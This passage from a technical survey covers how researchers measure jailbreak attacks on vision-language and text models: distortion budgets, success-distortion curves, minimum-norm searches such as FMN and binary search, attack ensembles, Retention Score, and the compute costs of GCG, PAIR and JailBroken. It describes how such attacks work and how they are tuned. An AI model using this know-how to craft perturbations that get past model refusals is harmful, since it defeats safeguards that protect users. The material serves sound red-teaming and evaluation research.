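One option is to re-optimise both attacks under a shared limit, as Boreiko and colleagues did for text. To stay within 16/255, the typographic attack would have to write the request across a photograph in letters at most 16 levels lighter or darker than the background. If the model couldn't read them, the attack would fail, but we would learn little about typographic attacks in normal use. Faint text may work better than expected. Kao and colleagues ask whether VLMs can read text that people can't see, and show images that jailbroke GPT-4o with text blended in at several strengths. But they show only a few such images, and their attack succeeded on about 1%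 of requests to that model overall.

The researcher can also set no limit on either attack, which fits the user who controls the whole input. The typographic image then stays as it is, and the noise attack may use any pixel values. Optimisers can do worse with more freedom, as Bailey and colleagues' unconstrained attack did. Images within 16/255 are still allowed, so the noise attack should be scored at the budget where it does best, as long as the researcher picks that budget on requests separate from those used for scoring.

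Kao and colleagues compared the two families without a shared distortion limit, on 500 requests to LLaVA-1.5. FigStep, the typographic attack, drew unsafe answers to 37% of them, and Qi and colleagues' noise attack drew unsafe answers to 36%. The model gave unsafe answers to 34% with no attack, so the test barely shows that either attack works, let alone which is better. The noise attack also needed the model's gradients, while FigStep did not.

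A second option is to match the attacks on how often a person or a filter catches them. The researcher would raise ε until reviewers flag, say, 10% of the noisy images, adjust the size or contrast of the lettering until they flag 10% of the typographic ones, and then compare success rates. This suits planted images, where the attacker's main constraint is avoiding detection. But the result depends heavily on the detector. Software that reads text in images could catch FigStep and miss the noise, while a detector of unusual pixel patterns could do the reverse. Human reviewers' flag rates depend on their instructions, since a screenshot full of text looks normal to a reviewer who doesn't read it. If the detector is a filter, the researcher also has to let both attacks adapt to it, or the comparison repeats the mistake of scoring the original PRS at 0%.

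The last option is to report the attacks in separate classes, with a success rate at each ε for the noise and a single success rate for the typographic image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set a precedent with a contest for attackers without a distortion limit. Defenders submitted models that tell birds from bicycles and had to avoid confident mistakes on whatever images attackers sent. Separate classes give no overall winner, but they are the safest choice when a study uses ε to probe a model's fragility, because a typographic image has no comparable distance to report. If the question is which attack a malicious user would choose, the researcher should drop the distortion limit for both attacks and hold the attackers' access and effort equal.

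## Drawing a curve of success against distortion

Once researchers choose a distortion measure, they can plot ASR against ε while keeping the effort budget fixed. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD gives only one point per run, so they have to run it separately at each ε on the plot.

### Running the attack at each budget

The researcher first chooses a grid of budgets. For an ℓ∞ attack on images, the grid could be 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 255, all in 255ths. A budget of 0 leaves the image unaltered, and a budget of 255/255 is unconstrained because every pixel can take any value. Doubling the budget each time covers a wide range with few runs. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), which tests image classifiers against many kinds of distortion, also uses doubling, with ten sizes from 6.25 to 3,200 for one attack.

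The grid should extend well beyond the usual budgets, because curves can cross there. Dong and colleagues compared two adversarially trained classifiers and found that TRADES was more accurate under attack than PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255).

Curves can also cross between two grid points, but the measured success rates sometimes rule this out. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of requests at 4/255, and attack B succeeds on 50% at 8/255. If success never falls as ε grows, then between those budgets A stays at or above 60% and B stays at or below 50%, so the curves can't cross there.

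The researcher then optimises a new perturbation at each ε. Making one perturbation at 32/255 and dividing every change by four to get a result for 8/255 takes less compute, but it can underrate the attack at small budgets, because changes optimised to work at full size may do nothing at a quarter of it.

The step size may also have to change with ε. In the appendix to their benchmark, Dong and colleagues describe running one iterative attack for 20 steps at every budget, usually with steps of 0.15 × ε. Twenty such steps add up to 3ε, enough to cross the permitted range from −ε to +ε. With a fixed step of 1/255, 20 steps could not have reached the edge of a 32/255 budget.

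Every point on the curve should get the same effort, but an amount that is enough at 4/255 may be too little at 64/255. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guidelines by Nicholas Carlini and eight co-authors, the number of steps an attack needs generally grows in proportion to the distortion allowed. Carlini and his co-authors suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether success rises. If it does, the original number was too small, and the curve shows what the attack achieves with that many steps rather than the best result possible at each ε.

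A long run produces many candidate images, and the last isn't always the best. Researchers therefore save copies of the image at regular intervals, called checkpoints, and pick one for each budget. They should pick the checkpoint by its success on validation requests, then score it on held-out requests that weren't used in the optimisation or the choice. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher scores each on 100 requests. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of five points, so the best of the ten will average about 58% if their errors are independent. Reporting that score would overstate the attack's success rate by about eight points. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) similarly use a validation set to tune an attack's settings, repeating the tuning for each new model.

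Finally, each point needs an interval. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), which studies VLM attacks other than jailbreaks, gives the mean and standard deviation of four independent runs at each ε. The standard deviation shows how much the score varies between runs but not how much it depends on which requests the researcher tested, so that needs an interval too.

### Checking the curve

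The 2019 guidelines were for people testing defences of image classifiers, but most of their checks also work for jailbreak curves with some changes.

They ask researchers to report a classifier's accuracy without any attack. For a jailbreak curve, the equivalent is the success rate at ε = 0, measured on the clean image with the same requests, judge and number of responses per request. If a model answers a harmful request 10% of the time when it sees the clean image, it will answer at least once in five tries 41% of the time. So if the altered image gets five tries and the clean image only one, the curve will rise from 10% to 41% even if the perturbation does nothing. A large jump between 0 and 1/255 is a reason to check whether both images got the same number of tries.

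The guidelines also call for checking that success rises with the perturbation budget. Every image within 8/255 of the original is also within 16/255, so the best image at 16/255 must do at least as well as the best one at 8/255. The guidelines' checklist requires a strict increase, which is too demanding because a curve can be flat where extra distortion doesn't help the attacker. A fall means either that the scores are noisy or that the search missed better images within its budget. If the fall is small compared with the intervals, more runs and more requests will show whether it is real. If it is real, the attack needs more steps or a better search.

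Jailbreak attacks can miss the better image even when the optimiser works well, because PGD lowers a loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean more successes under the judge. With a larger budget, a universal image may also overfit the requests used to make it and do worse on held-out ones. Similarly, an image made on a surrogate model may overfit the surrogate and do worse on the target model.

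With no limit on distortion, any attack on a classifier should reach 100% success, according to the guidelines, because the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. A jailbreak may not reach 100%, because there may be no image that gets the model to answer a particular request. The unconstrained result shows the attack's ceiling, which is its success rate when distortion no longer limits it. If the ceiling is 60%, the other 40% of requests fail for reasons other than the distortion limit, such as weak optimisation or a refusal that no image can overcome. When a bounded attack beats the unconstrained one, as in Bailey and colleagues' tests, the unconstrained search is failing, and the true ceiling is at least as high as the best bounded score.

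The evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers published in 2023, failed these checks. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) points out that in the developers' tests on handwritten digits, one attack's success fell from 20% at ε = 0.75 to under 10% at ε = 1.0. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so an attacker with ε = 1.0 could submit any image, yet the developers reported that attack success stayed below 30% even at ε = 2.0. Carlini took this as a sign that the attacks were too weak. He built an attack that first worked out the defence's secret settings by querying it, then reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.25.

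A weak attack can still produce a curve that passes every check. If an attack found only half of the possible jailbreaks at each budget, its curve would rise steadily but be too low throughout.

### Carrying solutions forward

Researchers can remove some dips by reusing solutions from smaller budgets. If the image found at 8/255 does better than the new one at 16/255, they use it at 16/255 as well. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) does something similar for classifiers. It runs fixed-budget attacks at several target distortions and keeps the smallest successful distortion for each image.

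Reusing an image found at a smaller budget is legitimate because an attacker with a larger budget could submit the same image, but the earlier runs count towards the effort. If an attack takes 1,000 steps at each of five budgets, its result at the fifth may depend on all 5,000 steps, so a rival attack should also be allowed 5,000 steps at that budget.

Carrying successes forward can also make luck look like success. Most classifiers give the same output every time for the same image, but a language model's response can vary between attempts. Suppose a model answers a request 10% of the time, whatever the image. A researcher generates one response at each of six budgets and carries any success forward. The chance of a recorded success by the sixth budget is 47%, even though the perturbations had no effect. The researcher can avoid this by carrying forward the image instead of the verdict and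 generating new responses to it at the larger budget.

For a universal attack, researchers should compare the new image with the earlier ones on validation requests, then score only the best one on held-out requests. Choosing the image by its held-out score would inflate the curve and guarantee that it never falls, which would make the check for dips useless. Researchers should therefore run that check before carrying any image forward.

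### Details that move the curve

Rounding matters most at small budgets. Optimisers work with fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole levels, so rounding can move each value by up to half a level. That is half the budget at 1/255 but only a 64th at 32/255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, expected rounding to weaken their attacks only slightly, but they still counted successes only after rounding. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 open-source tools for attacking classifiers and found that 14 had lower success rates when the images were stored as whole numbers. For eight of those, the success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points.

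Rounding can affect attacks on VLMs too. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that saving an image in 8-bit form and reloading it could stop the attack from working. Researchers should therefore save and reload each image before measuring its distortion or the attack's success.

Models usually resize an image before they process it, and a test that skips this step can overstate an attack's success. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), the average accuracy of several classifiers on the same attacked images was 86.16% without their usual preprocessing and 87.79% with it. The difference can be much larger for attacks that search by querying the model. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that adding one preprocessing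 step made such attacks up to seven times less effective.

The size of the loss also depends on whether the attacker planned for the step. *MissClick* (2026) tests attacks on models that locate buttons and other items on a screen. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%, but the attacker had not optimised for either step, so an adapted attack might do better. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) shows one way to take preprocessing into account. The image processor of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, blocks the gradients the attack needs, so the study optimises its images with an equivalent processor and scores them with the original.

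The starting image determines which changes a budget allows. A mid-grey pixel can become lighter or darker, but a black one can only become lighter. The starting image matters less as the budget grows, and ε = 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey, according to the 2019 guidelines. Attacks being compared should therefore start from the same images, preferably several of them. They should also get the same number of random starts, which begin the search at a random point within the budget. According to the guidelines, random starts can reduce the distortion an attack needs by 10%.

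Universal and per-request attacks need separate curves. A per-request attacker could use the best universal image for every request, so the best possible per-request curve is never below the best possible universal one. If a per-request attack scores higher at the same ε, that may be only because its task is easier.

### Summarising a curve in a few numbers

Researchers often want to reduce a curve to one or two numbers, but different summaries can rank the same attacks differently. In the earlier invented example, attack A needed distortions of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on its four inputs, and attack B needed 4, 4, 4 and 32.

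| Summary | Attack A | Attack B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ε with at least 50% success | 4/255 | 4/255 | Tie |
| Average success from 0 to 8/255 | 31% | 38% | B |
| Average success from 0 to 32/255 | 77% | 66% | A |

The ε at 50% success is the median of the smallest successful distortions. Mura and colleagues prefer it to the mean because a few extreme values affect it less. But it doesn't reflect the rest of the curve, so A and B tie even though B succeeds on 75% of inputs at 4/255. It also doesn't exist for an attack that never reaches 50% success, so *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) leaves such attacks out of its graphs of median distortion.

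The success rate at ε = 0 also affects this summary. Dong and colleagues tested two defences, RSE and Convex, against the same attack. RSE had the larger median distortion, 0.018 against 0.016, but Convex was more accurate at 8/255, 34.3% against 23.5%. This is probably because Convex already misclassified about a third of the images without an attack, so the attacker needed fewer new errors to reach 50%. Similarly, a VLM in Kim and colleagues' test gave unsafe answers to 39.2% of requests with a clean image, so an attack would need to add only about 11 points to reach 50%. The ε at 50% is therefore a poor way to compare attacks on different models.

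The area under the curve takes every budget into account, and dividing it by the width of the range gives the average success in the table. The result depends on where the range ends, so B has the higher average up to 8/255 but A has the higher average up to 32/255. Scionis and colleagues, who also use the area under the robust-accuracy curve in an attack optimality index, end the range where their pool of attacks reduces accuracy to zero. Jailbreak attacks may never reach 100% success, so researchers may have to choose another endpoint and state it. Large budgets also dominate the area, since half of the range from 0 to 32/255 lies above 16/255.

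Researchers can instead report success at several budgets, such as 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. This preserves more of the curve's shape, but it can miss points where curves cross between those budgets and any changes above the largest. It also lets researchers pick flattering budgets unless they choose them before seeing the results.

The budgets must be the same for every attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* instead chooses six sizes for each kind of attack, so that the resulting attacks are about as difficult for adversarially trained models as a set of ℓ∞ attacks. This helps when comparing defences across different kinds of distortion. But in a ranking of attacks, it would remove the difference that researchers want to measure, because a stronger attack would get smaller budgets.

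## Finding the smallest perturbation that works

A minimum-norm attack gives a whole success-distortion curve from one run per input. It records the smallest successful distortion it finds for each input, and the success rate at any ε is the share of inputs whose recorded distortion is at most ε.

Each recorded distortion is an upper bound on the true minimum. An attack may succeed with a change of 11 levels when a better search might have succeeded with 7. The true success rate at each ε is therefore at least as high as the curve shows, and more searching can raise the curve but never lower it. This reasoning suits image classifiers, for which researchers developed these attacks and where success means a wrong label.

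### Binary search around a fixed-budget attack

Researchers can turn any fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by searching over ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) starts ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure until the attack succeeds. If the first run succeeds, it halves ε until the attack fails. The smallest ε that works for that attack should then lie between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded, so each remaining run tests the midpoint.

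Suppose PGD can fool a classifier on one image only if ε is at least 10.9/255. Ten runs would go like this:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (in 255ths) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 10.75 |
| Succeeds? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The smallest success is 11/255, which is close to the true value. Cinà and colleagues use ten runs per image within a total of 2,000 passes through the model. That leaves about 200 passes per run, or 100 steps if each step needs a forward pass to get the model's output and a backward pass to get the gradient.

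If PGD fails at 8/255 only because such a short run gave it too few steps, the search never goes back below 8/255. The final answer is still a valid upper bound on the smallest perturbation that works, but a looser one.

### The fast minimum-norm attack

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, adjusts ε after every step instead of after every run. Its loss is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. This lead is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong, so checking for success costs nothing extra. FMN starts from the original image with ε = 0 and repeats three operations:

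1. It computes the lead and its gradient.
2. It resets the radius ε. Until an image has succeeded, FMN uses the gradient to estimate how large a change would bring the lead to zero, and sets ε to that size. After that, it shrinks ε by a small fraction whenever the current image succeeds and widens it by the same fraction whenever the current image fails. It also saves the closest successful image so far.
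3. It takes a gradient step that lowers the lead, then moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back inside it.

The estimate in the second operation assumes that the correct class's lead shrinks at a constant rate as the perturbation grows. If the correct class leads by 6 points, and moving every pixel value by one level in the best direction would cut the lead by 2, FMN allows 3 more levels. Later adjustments are much smaller. With a fraction of 5%, a success at 8/255 shrinks the radius to 7.6/255, and a failure at 7.6/255 then widens it to 7.98/255. The image keeps crossing the boundary between right and wrong answers, and FMN gradually reduces both the fraction and the step size so that the image settles close to the boundary.

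Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on seven classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. In the ℓ∞ norm, it came within 10% of its final distance after at most 34 queries. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, its median distance was 0.032, or about 8/255, the same as the best rival attack's.

To get those medians, Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result. When they used the same settings for all images, FMN's median rose only to 0.034, while the rival's rose to 0.044. FMN therefore depends less on tuning, which matters more to someone who can run an attack only once per image.

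They also compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet classifiers, giving each attack 1,000 queries. FMN did better on one classifier, 55.2% to 51.0% in the ℓ∞ norm, and the attacks tied at 49.0% on the other. The budget was 0.0004, about a tenth of one pixel level. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so the test compares the search methods but not attacks that someone could send as a normal picture.

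### The attack frontier and the optimality index

After running several attacks on the same inputs, researchers can measure how far each attack is from the attack frontier, which is the smallest successful distortion that any attack in the pool finds for each input. In the earlier invented example, attack A needed distortions of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the four inputs, and attack B needed 4, 4, 4 and 32, so their frontier is 2, 4, 4 and 16.

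To compare an attack with the frontier, researchers use the area under the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. A stronger attack has a smaller area because accuracy falls sooner. The area runs from zero to an upper limit ε₀, the smallest ε at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, which is 16 here. There is no need to draw the curve. An input that takes a distortion of d to fool the model adds d to the total, or ε₀ if d is larger than that, and the area is the average over all inputs:

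- Attack A: (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) / 4 = 7.5
- Attack B: (4 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 7.0
- Frontier: (2 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 6.5

The attack optimality index converts these areas into a score. If ρ₀ is the model's accuracy without an attack, then

index = (ρ₀ε₀ − attack's area) / (ρ₀ε₀ − frontier's area).

The product ρ₀ε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded. An attack scores 1 if it matches the frontier on every input and 0 if it never succeeds below the upper limit. The model in the example gets all four inputs right without an attack, so ρ₀ = 1. A scores (16 − 7.5) / (16 − 6.5) ≈ 0.89, and B scores (16 − 7.0) / (16 − 6.5) ≈ 0.95.

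B ranks first even though A succeeds on every input at 16/255 and B succeeds on only three. This happens because B needs twice as much distortion as A on input 4, but the index has an upper limit of 16 and counts both as 16. With an upper limit of 32, A would lead 0.96 to 0.82.

The index also depends on which other attacks are in the pool. Suppose a researcher adds attack C, which fools the model on input 4 at 4/255 and fails on every other input. The frontier becomes 2, 4, 4 and 4, so the upper limit drops to 4. A's index rises to 1 and B's falls to 0, although neither attack has changed. Such a large change is unlikely with a large pool, but an index means little without a list of the attacks in the pool. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their frontiers depend on the pool.

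### What AttackBench found

AttackBench applies this index to 20 attacks. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of them on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers. The implementations came from six public software libraries and from the inventors' code. Each could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and its final score was its average index across the classifiers.

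AttackBench enforces the limit by wrapping the model in a counter, which avoids editing each attack's code. Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes, the counter returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no progress. AttackBench also saves the closest successful image from any point in the run, because many implementations return the last image even when an earlier one was better.

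Fixed-budget attacks with a binary search over ε sometimes beat purpose-built minimum-norm attacks. In the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, they took the top four places, led by a version of APGD at 97.6%. The minimum-norm attack FMN was not in the top five there, though it tied for second on ImageNet with 98.2%, a point behind the leader. In the ℓ0 norm on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the purpose-built attack σ-zero scored 98.4%, and the best fixed-budget attack scored 66.7%.

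The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. In the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its inventors' code and about 26% with a library that restarts the search five times instead of once. The extra restarts used up the shared allowance before the search reached small values of ε. On ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, the inventors' code did worse, scoring 39.1% against 97.0% for another library.

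These scores are for each implementation at its default settings with 2,000 passes. An attack whose defaults suit a longer search may do much better with more passes, or with settings chosen for 2,000.

### Combining attacks within a query budget

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, because different attacks do best on different images. Running all of them would get closest to the frontier, but it would waste passes on attacks that add little. Scionis and colleagues instead select an ensemble, a set of attacks that share one allowance of passes. They start with no attacks and repeatedly either add one or give an existing one more passes, choosing the change that raises the average index most per extra pass. They record the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

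The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius during the run. It also includes random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. The method gives the attacks very different shares of the total passes. In the 12,000-pass ensembles, FMN gets 1,000 passes for ℓ∞ but 300 for ℓ1.

Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 classifiers and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others. This table shows the average index for each and the number of the 13 models on which the 12,000-pass ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

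| Norm | AutoAttack's index | Ensemble's index | At least as good on the index | At least as good at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles compared best with AutoAttack in the ℓ2 norm. With 4,000 passes, little more than half of what AutoAttack can need for one budget, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual ε on all 13 models. In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual ε, by an average of 0.2 percentage points of robust accuracy.

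The index comparison somewhat favours the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues had only ten points for AutoAttack's curve and joined them with straight lines. They also built the frontier from the same pool as the ensembles and left AutoAttack out.

### Adapting the method to jailbreaks

Because a language model's responses vary between attempts, "the smallest perturbation that works" needs a threshold for how often it must work, such as in at least half of the responses. Suppose the best image for a request succeeds 10% of the time at 4/255, 50% at 12/255 and 90% at 40/255. The request's minimum distance could be any of these three, depending on the threshold, so comparing attacks by distance requires using the same threshold for all of them.

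If one successful response counts as a jailbreak, a minimum-norm attack such as FMN would save the image and shrink the radius after a single lucky response, as if it had found a reliable jailbreak. Researchers therefore need to confirm each recorded image with new responses. Even with 20 responses, the measured success rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

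*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) tests added noise against Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes sound as input. Attacks optimised at ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.02 were not stable after the model was restarted, so the study reports the model's behaviour only at ε = 0.01.

Making the model always choose its most likely next word would remove most of the randomness but could hide jailbreaks. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a search for harmful responses whose relative likelihood is above a chosen threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, the jailbreak rate rose from 12.5% with a threshold of 1 to 24.2% with 10⁻⁴ and 31.3% with 10⁻⁸.

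FMN's loss becomes negative exactly when a classifier makes a mistake, but jailbreak attacks usually minimize a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to produce certain prewritten replies. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a loss of this kind. No particular value of this loss marks where a judge would start calling the response a success, so FMN can't estimate the distance to that point. *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that relying only on the image with the lowest loss was suboptimal.

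A jailbreak version of FMN would therefore have to generate and judge responses at every step. With 20 responses at each of 1,000 steps, that makes 20,000 responses per request. Binary search needs a verdict only at the end of each run, so ten runs with 20 responses each take 200 responses per request. That probably makes it the better starting point for jailbreaks.

Binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one ε would also succeed at any larger one. Jailbreak attacks sometimes violate this assumption. Kim and colleagues found that success generally rose up to 64/255 and then tended to drop slightly when they removed the limit. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), which tested an audio attack at three budgets, also found that success did not rise steadily with ε. A search that relies on one failed run may therefore skip a range of ε that contains a success. Repeating failed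 runs from new starting points would reduce this risk but take more compute.

Universal attacks don't fit the method well. They use one altered image for many requests, so there is no separate smallest distortion for each request. Researchers could look for the smallest distortion at which a single image works on, say, half of the requests, but that gives only one point on the curve. To get the rest, they would have to repeat the search for other fractions or run the attack at each budget.

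*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) uses a minimum-norm step in its attack but doesn't measure minimum distances. The attack builds one perturbation to work across many pictures. At each iteration, it computes the smallest change that would push one of the pictures towards a jailbreak and adds that change to the shared perturbation. The total must stay within a fixed ε, so the result is a success rate at that budget.

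Finally, the search fails on some requests. If a search up to 64/255 finds no perturbation that works, and hasn't missed one, the minimum distance is either above 64/255 or doesn't exist. Statisticians call such a value censored, meaning that only its lower limit is known. Leaving these requests out makes an attack look better than it is. Suppose an attack succeeds on three requests, at 3, 6 and 9 levels, and fails on two. The median of the successes is 6, but the median of all five is 9, because both failures rank above every success.

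Pintor and colleagues set the distance to infinity when an attack fails and to 0 when the classifier gets the image wrong without an attack. The second rule matters for weakly protected models. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, the judge counted 40% of an audio model's answers to unaltered harmful prompts as jailbreaks, so 40% of the distances for that model would be 0. The optimality index also needs a hand-picked upper limit if every attack in the pool fails on some requests.

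### The nearest multimodal studies

Four searches of the arXiv preprint server, two for image jailbreaks and two for audio, found no study that reports the smallest successful distortion for each request. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such a study may exist. The average distortions that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 are fairly close to this measure, but their search for a working distortion stopped at the first success.

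Among image attacks, *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) probably comes closest to finding the smallest perturbation that works. It adapts Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack, which minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times the attack loss. A larger c gives more weight to success and less to keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner's attack tries many values of c on each input to find the smallest change that works. *JaiLIP* instead fixes c at 0.01 for BLIP-2 and 1.0 for MiniGPT-4, and makes one image to work with many prompts. The result is one compromise between distortion and success, with no evidence that a smaller change would fail.

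They compared this image with PGD images on BLIP-2, using the share of responses that the Perspective API flagged for any kind of toxicity.

| Image | SSIM (higher is closer to the original) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | Flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 16/255 | 0.598 | 0.478 | 62.8% |
| PGD at 32/255 | 0.313 | 0.660 | 64.0% |
| JaiLIP | 0.474 | 0.628 | 69.2% |

JaiLIP's image is further from the original than the 16/255 image on both measures, although Mia and Amini call the two visually comparable. The comparison with 32/255 supports them better, since JaiLIP scores higher with less distortion. A minimum-norm evaluation would show how much distortion each method needs to reach the same success rate.

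For audio, *SpeechGuard* (2024) optimises a separate perturbation for each recording, as a minimum-norm evaluation requires. Its attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on four speech models when the recording had roughly a million times the power of the perturbation (60 decibels). Random noise succeeded less than 8% of the time. The study also plots the share of successful attacks against the number of iterations needed. Plotting that share against perturbation level instead would give a success-distortion curve, but this would require the quietest successful perturbation for each recording.

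### Retention Score

*Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) defines the minimum perturbation for a VLM jailbreak as the smallest change to an image that lowers the judge's probability of a non-toxic response to 0.5 or less. It estimates a lower bound on the size of that change without searching for the change itself. The estimate uses the judge's margin, which is the probability that a response is non-toxic minus the probability that it is toxic.

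To compute the score, they use an image generator to make many pictures similar to the original. They give each picture to the VLM with a set of prompts, and the judge rates the responses. The score is

√(π/2) × the average margin,

with negative margins counted as zero. If every response has a 0.8 probability of being non-toxic and 0.2 of being toxic, the margin is 0.6 and the score is about 0.75. Li, Chen and Ho present this as a guarantee that no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.75 can make the responses toxic.

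The guarantee looks weaker than that, because the proof covers only an average over generated pictures, not each picture. It also relies on a theorem about random noise added directly to an input, but here the noise goes into an image generator, which can transform it in complicated ways.

The score's limited range is also a problem. A margin can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed √(π/2), or about 1.25, however robust the model is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by just 1/255 gives an ℓ2 distortion of about 1.5. The score therefore can't certify resistance to perturbations close to the usual budgets of 8/255 or 16/255. Closed models' scores also cluster near the maximum, with GPT-4V and three of the four safety settings of Google's Gemini scoring between 1.19 and 1.25.

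The score may still be useful for ranking models cheaply. Li, Chen and Ho compared it with Qi and colleagues' attack at 16/255 on three VLMs:

| Model | Retention Score for images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% |

The model with the highest score was the hardest to attack, and the one with the lowest score was the easiest. But with three models, the rankings by score and by difficulty would match by chance one time in six, and the pattern does not hold within LLaVA. Of the four groups of face pictures tested on it, pictures of men had both the lowest score and the lowest attack success rate. Computing the score was 5 to 31 times faster than running the image attack.

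Retention Score can't rank attacks, because its calculation doesn't involve an attack. A low score means the judge was already close to calling the model's ordinary responses toxic, but it doesn't measure how small a change an attacker could find.

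## Counting compute and queries

A success-distortion curve holds the effort budget fixed, so researchers need a unit for measuring the effort of very different attacks. Steps are too rough a measure for this. An attack may spend any of the following:

- target calls
- gradient passes through the target or a surrogate
- attacker-model calls, in which a second language model writes or rewrites the input
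- judge calls
- wall time, the hours an attack takes on particular hardware
- one-off preparation, such as optimising a universal image or writing a template

Judge calls count as part of the attack only if the attacker uses the verdicts, for example to decide when to stop. If a researcher judges only the final response, the judge is part of the evaluation. Wall time is the hardest of these measures to compare, because it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. The text attack BEAST originally stopped after one minute, but Boreiko and colleagues replaced that limit with 40 steps to make BEAST comparable with the other attacks.

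### Counting floating-point operations

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put target, gradient, attacker and judge costs on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. For one forward pass through a language model,

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L,

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass.

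One study tested three text attacks: the rewriting attack PAIR, the gradient attack GCG, and JailBroken, which used one of eight kinds of ready-made template, chosen at random for each try. After every try, a judge model with 8 billion parameters rated the response, and the attack stopped at its first success.

This table gives the compute each component uses for a target with 7 billion parameters, in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs). The lengths come from the middle of the paper's ranges, except the 700 tokens in a rewrite, which are an assumption.

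| Component | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| One response from the target | 2 × 7 billion × 250 | 3.5 |
| One rewrite by a 7-billion attacker model | 2 × 7 billion × 700 | 9.8 |
| One verdict from the judge | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
| One GCG search step | 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 | 183 |

GCG uses a lot of compute because each step tests 128 candidate changes, with one forward pass per candidate. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the gradient as three more passes, for a total of 131. A full step of JailBroken requires a response and a verdict, which take about 36 TFLOPs. PAIR also rewrites the prompt, which raises the total to about 45 TFLOPs per step. GCG has its search instead of the rewrite, and its total is about 219 TFLOPs.

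The verdict takes nine times as much compute as the response it rates, but the paper's published totals can't include verdicts of that length. JailBroken's reported compute for reaching half of the requests on a 7-billion-parameter model is 22.8 TFLOPs, less than a single verdict in the table. The absolute totals therefore need caution. Counting the judge's full compute would also narrow the gap between GCG and the two attacks that use less compute, since it would add the same amount to every step.

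### The risk-compute curve

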